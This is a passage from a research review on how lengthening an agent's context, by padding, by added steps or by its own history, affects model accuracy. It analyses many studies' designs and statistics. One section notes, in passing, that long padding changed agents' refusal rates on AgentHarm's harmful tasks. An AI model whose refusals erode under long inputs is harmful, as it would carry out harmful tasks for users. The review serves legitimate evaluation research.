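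The eight tasks were judging sentiment, solving arithmetic problems, telling odd numbers from even ones, sorting news by category, identifying languages, counting people's names, counting the word "women", and identifying the sense of the word "apple". The researchers used only items that every model had answered correctly when each item was given alone. As the number of items grew, success rates fell gradually, then steeply. With 1,000 items or more, no model succeeded more than 40% of the time, and with 2,000, every model was below 20%.

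The researchers lengthened each item, without adding more items, by attaching seven repetitions of a short irrelevant passage beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue". This raised the average item from about 136 tokens to 326, but success at each number of items stayed about the same. The researchers also compared sets of naturally short and long items. Across all these prompts, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. With the number of items held fixed, the correlation with length was between −0.05 and +0.12, never reliably different from zero. The researchers did not run these tests on the most expensive models.

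The prompts in this study overlap in length with those in the other studies, but the contrast between short and long prompts is much smaller. Based on the averages, noise lengthened the prompt for a set of 100 items from roughly 13,600 tokens to 32,600. The longer prompt roughly matches the longest in Du and colleagues' tests, but the shorter one is already past 7,000 tokens, by which point the small models in those tests had lost much of their accuracy. At 1,000 items, the noise added about 190,000 tokens, but success was already so low that it had little room to fall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that extremely long inputs might have shown a stronger effect. They also labeled the noise as irrelevant, which may have made it easier to ignore.

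The evidence that added items do harm is stronger, and *Reasoning Shift* includes a similar result. Putting a second maths problem in the prompt added little text but lowered Gemma 4 31B's average accuracy per problem from 72.7% to 52.8%, while the Shakespeare padding lowered it only to 67.0%. The second problem did at least as much harm as the padding for all five models on the olympiad problems, but the results were mixed on a set of science questions.

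Much of the decline with more items could come from compounding errors. If a model misjudges one item in a thousand, it gets every item right in about 37% of sets of 1,000 and 14% of sets of 2,000. But rare, independent errors would usually leave only one or two wrong items in a failed set. When the researchers asked for an answer to each item, Grok 4 Fast's failed sets contained 117 wrong items on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's contained 5.5. Some models evidently handle individual items much worse when given many.

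### Choosing the padding

Repeating a block of text is an easy way to fill a prompt, but the repetition itself can affect the answers. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) studied whether an agent built on Claude Sonnet kept its assigned character in a long context. Tanner asked it each of three questions 50 times and measured how much the opening words of its answers differed between questions. These openings became slightly more alike when the same bureaucratic text was repeated to fill about 143,000 tokens.

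Tanner originally interpreted this as drift caused by context length. A later test with varied bureaucratic text of the same total length showed no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens. In the revised paper, Tanner attributes the earlier result to repetition.

This correction covers one agent and concerns the wording of answers rather than task success. The measure also started at its maximum, so it could only change if answers to different questions began to share their opening words. The result is therefore weak evidence that long, varied contexts are harmless, but it is a good reason to test a second kind of padding before attributing an effect to length.

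The same concern applies to Levy and colleagues' copied paragraphs and to the tens of thousands of blank spaces, which are also repetitive. The masked padding avoids this problem because the model never attends to it. But repetition doesn't always do harm. The noise in Chen and colleagues' study was also repetitive and had little effect.

Researchers also cannot easily predict which text will be neutral. Levy and colleagues expected unrelated book extracts to be easier to ignore than paragraphs from other questions of the same type, but the extracts hurt most models' performance more. Chroma found that all 18 models did better when the sentences of the haystack were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Testing several kinds of padding shows how much of an effect depends on the kind used.

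Padding should not give the model extra work. Chroma's report describes Latent List, a test in which a model tracks a series of operations on a list. Extra operations that cancel each other out lower accuracy more than extra print statements do. Neither kind changes the answer, but the model has to follow the cancelling operations to work out that they have no effect.

The position of the padding affects what a test measures. Padding separates the evidence from the question if it goes between them, but not if it goes before both. In Levy and colleagues' tests, accuracy was often highest when the relevant paragraphs came last. Du and colleagues put the question after the padding, as did Rodionov and colleagues, so the model read it just before answering. Putting the padding after the question would test whether a model still follows an instruction from thousands of tokens earlier, which is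 closer to what an agent has to do when its task description is at the start of a long context.

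## Lengthening an agent's context while its task stays the same

When padding lowers an agent's accuracy at each step, the losses compound. If per-step accuracy drops from 99% to 97%, the success rate on a task that requires 20 correct steps falls from 82% to 54%. Drops reported for agents are therefore not directly comparable with those for single questions.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring decisions one at a time. An agent made 80 decisions, four in each of 20 tasks. It got all of them right without padding and 77 right with about 1,200 tokens of inert text, a difference small enough to be chance. In an earlier version, the padding introduced the name of a new artifact, and accuracy was 75–80%. The paper does not count that version as a clean test of length because the new name interfered with cues in the task.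 The padding's content mattered more than its length here, but 1,200 tokens is very little text for an agent.

### Padding a tool-use task

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added far more padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents carry out harmful or harmless tasks with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. The paper used the easiest version of each task, which names the first tool to call and gives step-by-step instructions. It added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of text either before or after the task description, while the instructions, tools and required steps stayed the same.

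When random tokens were added after the description of harmless tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's average score fell from about 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's score dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, although its context window holds 2 million. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only 10 points, but this result is hard to interpret because the paper lists the model's window as 128,000 tokens, less than the longest padding. GPT-5's score was stable up to 10,000 tokens, where the researchers stopped testing it because of the cost.

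This is good evidence that extra text can make GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast fail at a task they could otherwise do. Random tokens are unlike anything an agent normally reads, so the researchers also padded the context with fiction, Wikipedia articles on the task's subject, and descriptions of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, followed by Wikipedia, random tokens and other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order. Both models lost performance faster when the padding came after the task description than before it.

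The researchers compared types and positions of padding only on the harmful tasks, where a refusal lowers the score and the refusal rate changed with padding. The order is therefore weak evidence about the agent's ability to do the task. Descriptions of other tasks might also do the most harm simply because an agent that reads its own task and then a long list of others may be unsure which one the user wants. In that case, the padding has changed the task.

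### Irrelevant history in a web agent's context

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each of 56 web tasks into two parts, the second of which made sense only to an agent that remembered the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near a certain airport and later have to find restaurants "near that airport". Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated web tasks until the context reached a set length between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. Each step in these records contained a thought, an action, a reflection and the address of the current page. The researchers left out any task that the agent could reasonably have mistaken for the first part.

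Without inserted history, the models completed 40–50% of the tasks. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7% and o4-mini's from 46.2% to 21.2%. The paper's summary reports a fall to below 10%, which describes only the weaker results. The models date from early 2025, and the tests ran on live websites, which can change between runs.

The second part of the task differed slightly between conditions. The agent began it on the right website in the unpadded condition, but in the padded conditions the researchers placed it on the last page of the last inserted task. It then had to realise that it was in the wrong place, recall the right site and go back there, which added a decision and at least one required step.

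This difference seems to account for much of the loss. Chung and colleagues counted how often the agent returned to the right site and how often it then completed the task. The table shows their results as percentages of runs, pooled over the padded lengths (up to 75,000 tokens for Llama 4). The last column follows from the others.

| Model | Did not return | Returned but failed | Returned and succeeded | Success among runs that returned |
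|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 48.0 | 26.9 | 25.1 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0 | 21.0 | 7.0 | 25 |
| Llama 4 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 17.1 | 29 |
| o4-mini | 40.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 37 |

When Claude 3.7 returned to the right site, it succeeded about as often as the models did without padding. The other three models still did worse, so getting back to the site was not their only problem. The comparison probably makes all four look better than they are, because the tasks on which an agent returns to the right site may be easier.

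*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of agent failures, describes this experiment as the same task in a longer history. It attributes the failures mainly to loops and lost objectives "rather than to outright retrieval failure". The table doesn't support that contrast, since agents failed to return to the right site in 40–72% of runs. It is also hard to distinguish a lost objective from a failure to retrieve it from the context. In one case, the agent had to find the park map for Six Flags in Mexico, but the last inserted task was a search for restaurants on Yelp. Agents in this position tended to keep looking for restaurants.

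Most failed runs ended at the step limit. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini got stuck repeating an ineffective action in more than 40% of all their runs, while Claude 3.7 did so in 17% and more often wandered through the wrong pages. The mix of failures showed no clear trend with context length. The researchers also say that success dropped sharply as soon as they inserted any history, as we would expect if being on the wrong page did much of the harm. A short irrelevant history that ends on the wrong page, or a long one that ends on the right page, would test this directly.

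Chung and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't shorten the context. Before each action, the model summarized the parts of the history that mattered for the current task, and the harness added that summary to the context. Success at 150,000 tokens rose modestly for Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Since nothing was removed, the gain suggests that part of the loss came from failing to pick out the relevant text while also choosing an action.

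### A larger environment under the same instruction

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) keeps the instruction fixed and lengthens the context indirectly, by enlarging the mailboxes, databases and files that the agent has to read. Its 15 tasks come from the Tool Decathlon. In one, the agent collects details of final exams from a course website and from emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet in order of start time. A generator can fill this environment with any number of courses, announcements and emails.

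The researchers measured the size of an environment by running a script that makes the tool calls needed to retrieve everything an agent would have to read, then counting the tokens in the results. They built environments of seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five versions of every task at each size, so each model attempted 75 tasks per size. The table gives each model's success rate in percent for five of the sizes.

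| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

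*LOCA-bench* lengthens the context "while keeping the underlying task semantics fixed", according to its conference abstract. The instruction stays the same, but the agent has more work to do. More courses mean more exams to find, match and enter. In another task, the agent must list every product in an online shop that meets certain criteria. One agent fetched the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. At 100 products a call, searching that whole shop takes at least three calls, while a shop with up to 100 products needs only one. Between the 8,000-token and 128,000-token environments, the average number of tool calls rose from 21.0 to 77.7 for Claude 4.5 Opus and from 23.8 to 48.2 for GPT-5.2.

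How much of the decline compounding errors could explain depends on whether the risk of error comes with each tool call or with each record the agent has to read and handle. If every call has the same chance of going wrong, GPT-5.2's 72.0% success rate over 23.8 calls implies 98.6% reliability per call, and 48.2 calls would give a success rate of 51%. If the risk comes with each record instead, the predicted success rate is 0.72¹⁶, or 0.5%, because the larger environment holds 16 times as much text. The table gives the same rough calculation for four models, in percent.

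| Model | Measured at 8,000 tokens | Predicted at 128,000, equal risk per call | Predicted at 128,000, equal risk per unit of text | Measured at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.0 | 86 | 52 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 51 | 0.5 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 44 | 0.1 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 68 | 2 | 10.7 |

All four models did worse than predicted by assuming that every call carries the same risk of failure, so context rot may have contributed. Three of them did better than predicted by assuming that every unit of text carries the same risk. That second prediction is too pessimistic, because some failures in a small environment are unrelated to the amount of text, and because success rates averaged over tasks of different difficulty don't compound as a single task's would. Still, the two predictions are so far apart that the success rates alone can't show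 how much harm the longer context did.

Claude 4.5 Opus falls below both predictions, but its runs also outgrew its context window. The window holds 200,000 tokens, and the average run in the 128,000-token environments produced about 433,000. The harness kept only the most recent text, so the agent had to repeat calls whose results it had lost. In the 64,000-token environments, the average run was 114,000 tokens, which fits in the window. If every unit of text carries equal risk, the expected result there is 72%. The measured result, 65.3% over 75 attempts, is statistically indistinguishable from that prediction.

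Some runs got shorter at the largest environment size. When the environment doubled from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, MiniMax-M2.1's average run shrank from 134,000 tokens to 82,000, and its success rate fell from 20.0% to 5.3%. GLM-4.7 shows the same pattern. Longer contexts can't explain these drops, because the contexts were shorter on average. The agents seem to have stopped before they had read enough. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models become "impatient" as text accumulates, but the agents may instead put in a similar effort whatever the size of the job, as in *ProgramDistill*.

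Other failures look more like context rot. In one run, the agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46. In another, it ignored an explicit instruction to keep the column names of an existing file. Zeng and colleagues rarely saw such failures in small environments. However, a larger environment contains more values to copy, which gives the agent more chances to copy one wrongly.

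The researchers then tried several ways of managing the context in the 128,000-token environments. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Deleting old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Deleting old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Telling the model how much room is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
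| Letting the model keep memory files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Letting the model call tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Deletion and compaction changed little, but many Gemini and GPT-5.2 runs probably never triggered them. For these models, the harness applied them only after the context passed 200,000 tokens, and runs without them averaged 101,000 tokens for Gemini and 141,000 for GPT-5.2. With 75 attempts per cell, a difference of two or three points is also only one or two tasks.

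Calling tools from code helped all three models and raised Claude 4.5 Opus from 34.0% to 40.0%. For instance, the model writes a program that goes through every page of a product list and returns only the matches. This keeps most of the text out of the context, but it also replaces dozens of separate decisions with one loop and leaves the filtering to code, which is exact. The gain could therefore come as much from the model having less work to do as from the shorter context.

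### Wrong material of equal length

A researcher can separate the effects of content and length by replacing part of the context with different text of the same length. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* includes such a test, in which an agent had 24 turns to complete ten interdependent tasks in a simulated project. After turn 10, either a real or an irrelevant digest of at most 265 tokens replaced the agent's older history. The real digest listed facts the agent had already observed. The irrelevant one had the same format, position and token limit, but described tasks and resources that did not exist in the project. Both kept the facts that the agent could not look up again.

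A DeepSeek agent made an average of 31.9 lookup calls per run with the irrelevant digest and 20.4 with the real one, and the number was higher with the irrelevant digest in all 20 pairs of runs. Completion was 81% with the irrelevant digest and 75% with the real one, a difference within the range of chance, so a study that measured only completion would have missed the effect.

In this comparison, the agent both lost real facts and received false ones. A third condition, with no digest, helps separate the two effects. The agent made about 27 calls in that condition, so real facts saved roughly 7 calls and invented ones added roughly 5. Invented facts did not add calls for GPT-5.5, which made 20.1 calls with real facts, 27.4 with invented ones and 29.6 without a digest.

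The effect also disappeared in both models when the digest was limited to 100 tokens. The researchers designed the irrelevant digest after seeing their other results, and they did not determine whether the agents looked things up because the content was useless or because it contradicted what the agents could see. Either way, length can't explain the difference between the two digests.

### When the history is the agent's own

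The text that builds up in an ordinary run contains facts that the agent needs, methods that worked, and failed attempts, so it is neither random nor irrelevant. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's own history helps or harms it. Six models first completed a task with a simulated calendar, task list or mail client, and then received a second task of the same kind. In some runs, the service changed between the two tasks without notice. For example, the field "attendees" might be renamed "guests", and the service would accept the old name but ignore it.

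Some changes altered what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. When the documentation did not explain the meaning, agents succeeded in 63% of the second tasks with no history, 100% with valid history, and 23% with out-of-date history. The valid and out-of-date histories came from the same tasks and differed only in the version of the service, so the 77-point gap between them is due to content. Adding useful text to the context also raised success from 63% to 100%, an effect that tests using only irrelevant padding cannot detect.

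The out-of-date history hurt performance even when the agent could easily have found the change. With complete documentation, agents without a history succeeded in 88–100% of tasks and agents with an out-of-date one in 26–49%. Agents with a history, valid or not, searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. They copied their earlier call instead. These results came from short contexts with a single earlier task, and the failure became more common as the number of earlier tasks grew. In a log of ordinary runs, that increase would look like an effect of context length.

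Histories that researchers write can hide the problem. When Xu and colleagues included one step in the history where the agent checks its work, most of the harm disappeared, because agents copied the check along with the call. An experiment that uses such histories may therefore measure the habits its designers wrote into them.

Records of failed attempts seem to affect performance too. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four models on difficult web searches. The models often gave up, or offered a wrong answer they were unsure of, long before the context window was full. A language model labeled the steps where the agent was struggling, meaning that it was repeating failed attempts or making no progress. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with a larger share of such steps generally ended in an inconclusive failure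 more often. Longer runs also generally failed this way more often than shorter runs with a similar share of such steps.

Both patterns could mean that length and failed attempts each do harm, but neither shows it, because hard questions lead to both more failed attempts and longer searches. Telling the agent to keep searching after it gave up hardly helped. On one benchmark, GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive failures fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

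An experiment could edit these histories instead of only sorting them. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a suitable control for multi-turn interactions, in which neutral text replaces a model's earlier replies. One condition uses a short phrase, and another repeats that phrase until it is as long as the original reply. Comparing the original with the long replacement measures the effect of the replies' content, and comparing the two replacements measures the effect of their length. The long replacement is repetitive, though, so adding a third version with varied neutral text would make the comparison more reliable. In an agent's history, the tool results would have to stay in place, because replacing them would remove facts that the task requires.

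## Adding more steps of equal difficulty

Unlike padding, which adds text without adding work, this control adds steps that are all equally hard, so an agent that fails late in a run can't have failed because the hardest steps came last. Whole-task success still falls as steps are added, because the chance of an error compounds. If per-step accuracy stays level, compounding explains the whole decline, but if it falls, something else must be changing during the run.

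If an agent performs worse as steps of equal difficulty are added, the cause could be the length of the context, the errors in it, or both, because more steps bring more text and more mistakes. Separating these causes requires a second manipulation, such as changing what the history contains while keeping the number of steps the same.

### A running total with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used a very simple task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the researchers name one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right replies are 88 and then 57. The task requires no planning, because the researchers specify each step, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in the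 model's context.

The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

For compounding alone to halve success in 15 turns, per-turn accuracy would have to be about 95.5%. A model that is nearly perfect on the first turn should take many more turns to fall that far if its accuracy stays constant. Sinha and colleagues measured each turn separately and found that accuracy fell as the run went on. They scored each reply against the model's previous total, so mistakes carried forward from earlier turns don't explain this fall.

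The researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. Models stayed nearly perfect over long series of turns when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two random numbers. The lookup-only conversations got longer with every turn, so a growing context didn't noticeably harm simple lookups. Accuracy declined when the model had to carry a result forward from one turn to the next. The decline was slow when the researchers supplied each number and the model only had to add it to its running total, and faster in the full task.

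### Editing the history

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained more wrong totals. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with ones they had written in the same format, and chose what share of them was wrong.

When every total in the history is correct, earlier errors cannot be the cause of any loss of accuracy between the first turn and turn 100. Histories with different shares of wrong totals have the same number of turns and almost the same length, so a difference in accuracy between them at turn 100 comes from the errors.

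| Models | Accuracy at turn 100 after a correct history | Effect of more errors in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Gemma 3, up to 32 billion parameters, no thinking | Below first-turn accuracy, but better in larger models | Accuracy falls |
| Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, no thinking | Nearly perfect | Accuracy falls |
| Qwen3 with thinking | Stable | None, even when every earlier total is wrong |

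The main evidence for self-conditioning is that, for the largest models, 100 turns of correct history did almost no harm, but a history of the same length with errors in it did. Making models larger therefore seems to fix the harm from long context but not the harm from earlier errors. According to one figure caption in the paper, self-conditioning increases with model size, but a larger drop could also occur because a model that starts out nearly perfect has more accuracy to lose.

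Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a conversation full of wrong totals may be another wrong total.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports that an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next. In ordinary runs, errors can cluster because one stretch of the task is hard. Editing the history is better evidence that errors cause later errors, because the researchers decided where the errors went.

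Some of the apparent self-conditioning could be attempts at correction, because a model that noticed a wrong total and returned to the true one would lose credit for that turn. Such attempts probably explain only a small part of the effect. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six values in one turn, so they are unlikely to have recomputed a total from scratch at turn 100.

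### Why thinking might help

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why the thinking models did not self-condition. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which may make a model less likely to continue the pattern in its context. The harness also deleted the models' reasoning from the history after each turn, which may have made each turn more independent of the previous ones.

The researchers inspected the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier totals. A model that doesn't use its last total has to add up all the values again. If the models did this, thinking protected them by letting them use a method that doesn't depend on earlier answers. The result would then not show that thinking models resist self-conditioning in a long coding task, where they have to build on their earlier work.

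Prompting Gemma 3 models to write out their reasoning was not enough to stop them from self-conditioning, even when the researchers generated a matching explanation for every wrong answer in the history.

Asking models to check their previous total before continuing helped Gemma 3 in the early turns, but the checks used up the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

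Removing old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when the harness kept only the most recent turns in its context, and smaller windows gave better results. This doesn't show whether the length of the context or the errors in it caused the degradation, because a smaller window reduces both. Removing old turns also works only because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past.

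### Self-conditioning in realistic tasks

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They read existing annotations and counted the failures in which an agent kept repeating a mistake or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier output. They estimate that such failures made up 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants.

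These percentages show how common the pattern is among failures, but they are weak evidence that earlier errors caused it. In one WebShop run, the agent endlessly reworded its search and paged through irrelevant results. It may have been copying its own behaviour, but an agent that doesn't know how to find the product would also keep searching, whatever its context contained. The count also leaves out successful runs, where agents may repeat mistakes before they recover. The researchers note that judging whether a step is correct in these benchmarks is subjective, which is why they built the artificial task.

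### Whether the steps really stay equally hard

The running total has at most two digits after the first turn but usually has three later, which may make the addition harder.

The size of this drift follows from the task's design. A random whole number between −99 and 99 has a variance of 3,300, so if every turn used a fresh number, the total after 100 turns would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 3,300), or about 570. But each word keeps its number for the whole run and can come up several times, which makes large totals more likely. With 100 random picks from 100 words, the expected sum of the squared counts is 199 instead of 100, and the standard deviation is √(199 × 3,300), or about 810. About 72% of totals have at least three digits at turn 20, and about 90% do at turn 100.

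This drift weakens the comparison between the first turn and turn 100 after a correct history. A small model may do worse at turn 100 because the conversation is longer or because the numbers are larger. The drift hardly affects the evidence for self-conditioning, which compares histories at the same turn, where the true totals are equally large. It also doesn't seem to hurt the largest models, which were nearly perfect at turn 100. Asking for only the last two digits of the total would remove the drift.

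Drift of this kind can affect only one part of a step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger with 400 records and scored several parts of each reply separately. The model had to number each record, write its code in capital letters and add two integers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran the test 20 times with the model's thinking turned off, then repeated it on a second machine.

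The numbering was perfect for all 8,000 steps on both machines. On the first machine, the error rate for codes and sums stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. These errors were 1.3 times as frequent after step 200 as before, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to more than a doubling. Duplicate recognition clearly got worse, with the chance of a first mistake rising from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

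Part of that rise comes from the test's design. A repeat from 150 or 300 steps earlier can only occur late in the run, so the late repeats include the hardest ones. For repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. But it also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 new records before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. By then it had many more codes to confuse with one another, and Serval acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of having more codes from the effects of time and context length.

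Serval also put a wrong number into the history, 10 above the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. This is different from self-conditioning because the model made no new mistakes. It added one correctly at every later step, but a score based on the true count would record an error each time.

Serval also tested extra steps combined with extra text. When a block of irrelevant prose and invented codes came before each record, the numbering failed in all 20 runs. Context length is an unlikely cause, because at step 100 the block made the median prompt only about 800 tokens longer, and the runs without blocks soon passed that length with no numbering errors. A shorter, task-relevant block listing the codes already seen also broke the numbering in every run. These results cover one small model, and the blocks had no clear effect on the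 codes and sums.

### Steps beyond the training length

Steps that look equally hard to a person may not be equally hard for a model that has only practised short tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* describes a model that was trained on four-stage workflows and then chose every action correctly in new workflows of that length. Its accuracy after stage four fell to 68.8% in eight-stage workflows and 50.4% in sixteen-stage ones. All the earlier actions in these tests were correct, so neither compounding errors nor self-conditioning can explain the fall.

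Training on the longer workflows changed the result, so at least part of the fall came from unfamiliar length. According to the paper, longer workflows also had more and larger files and other products in the context, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of these from the effect of the number of stages.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* applies the same control to training. Its tasks use identical decision rules and differ only in the number of actions. Adding actions alone made training unstable, because it was harder to find a successful sequence and to tell which actions had made it succeed. Models trained on shortened versions later did better on longer ones. A decline on long tasks can therefore reflect how a model was trained as well as how it handles a long context.

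### Separating step count from context length

Mittal tried to separate the number of steps from context length in a larger experiment, with nine models and 10,664 analysed runs. The experiment used the hidden chain of nodes and three families of tasks that give the model a series of operations: updating several account balances, following a variable through successive assignments, and applying edits to a piece of text in order.

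For these three families, Mittal gave the model the same operations in three ways, which the paper calls regimes:

| Regime | How the operations arrive | Change in log-odds of success per doubling of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One per turn, with the full history | −0.44 |
| Compressed | One per turn, with recent history and a carried-over state | −0.69 |
| Padded | All in a single turn | −0.40 |

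At these slopes, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time with two operations would succeed 41% of the time with 32 operations (four doublings) in the natural regime, 20% in the compressed regime and 45% in the padded regime. The real padded runs started from a lower success rate.

Mittal's case for step count over context length rests mainly on the compressed regime, where success falls with more steps even when the context stays short. But that decline would be expected from compounding anyway, and the loss of earlier reasoning could have hidden any benefit from the shorter context.

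The sliding window in Sinha and colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect and made the model last longer, probably because the two tasks need different amounts of information from earlier steps. One number is enough to continue a running sum, whereas an agent that manages several accounts needs every balance, and an error in the carried-over state affects everything that follows.

The padded regime doesn't settle the question either. Despite its name, it contains no filler. Mittal put all the operations into one message, so the message still got longer with every operation. Comparing this regime with the natural one tests whether spreading the work over many turns matters. Their slopes are too close to tell apart, which is some evidence that it doesn't matter much on average.

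When Sinha and colleagues divided a fixed number of additions into turns of different sizes, Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst with medium-sized turns. An average over nine models could hide differences like these. A direct test of context length would keep the number of operations fixed and add irrelevant text. None of Mittal's three regimes does this.

The regimes also leave out the hidden chain, the task with the steepest decline. Mittal ran it only with the full history, so its results can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of longer context. Every link requires the same action, which makes compounding easy to check. Compounding predicts that an agent's success rate on sixteen links will be the square of its rate on eight. The table shows success rates in percent for six of the models.

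| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | Compounding prediction for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 | 44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 93 | 67 | 0 | 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 73 | 7 | 13 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 7 | 13 | 33 | 2 |

The three largest models did worse on sixteen links than compounding predicts, two of them by a wide margin, so their accuracy per link probably fell. The longer context could be one reason. The models may also have stopped following the required format. Across the study, 21% of runs contained a reply that the harness could not read as a valid action, and this was more common on longer tasks.

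The figures are rough because each probably rests on 15 runs, as they are all multiples of one fifteenth. Qwen2.5-7B did better on sixteen links than on four. The results show seven of the nine models at or near their maximum on two links, although the paper states eight. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which succeeded in 20% of two-link runs, and Llama-3.2-1B, which succeeded in none.

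### Average accuracy and average reliability

Mittal also reports that mean per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the risk of failure rises during a run. But the paper finds that agents rarely recover from an error. If every step after a mistake counts as wrong, average accuracy has to fall even when the risk at each step stays constant.

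Suppose an agent that has made no mistakes so far has a 5% chance of making one at each of 15 steps, and never recovers once it does. The average share of correct steps is 86% over the first five steps and 51% over the last five. This fall is larger than the one Mittal measured, even though the risk stayed constant. To show that the risk rises, a study would have to count only the runs that had made no mistake so far, or score each step against the previous state, as Sinha and colleagues did.

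The study's projections for longer tasks also don't match the mean reliability of 0.61. The mismatch affects the projected 42% at eight steps and the projections at every other length.

| Steps | Success projected by Mittal | Success if every step has reliability 0.61 | Constant reliability that would give the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 2% | 89.7% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 93.4% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.005% | 94.6% |
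| 30 | 30% | Below 0.001% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 24% | Below 0.001% | 98.6% |

No single reliability fits all five projections, as expected if they average over the study's 36 combinations of model and task. If nine of the 36 never failed and the rest always did, the average would be 25% at any number of steps. The projected 24% at 100 steps therefore mostly reflects how many combinations were nearly perfect, not the chance that a particular agent will finish a 100-step task.

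The three proprietary models in the study are GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Stronger models can carry out far more steps. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 added 2,176 dictionary values in a single turn with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 9,700 additions. These additions all arrived in one message, so the model had no earlier answers of its own to condition on.

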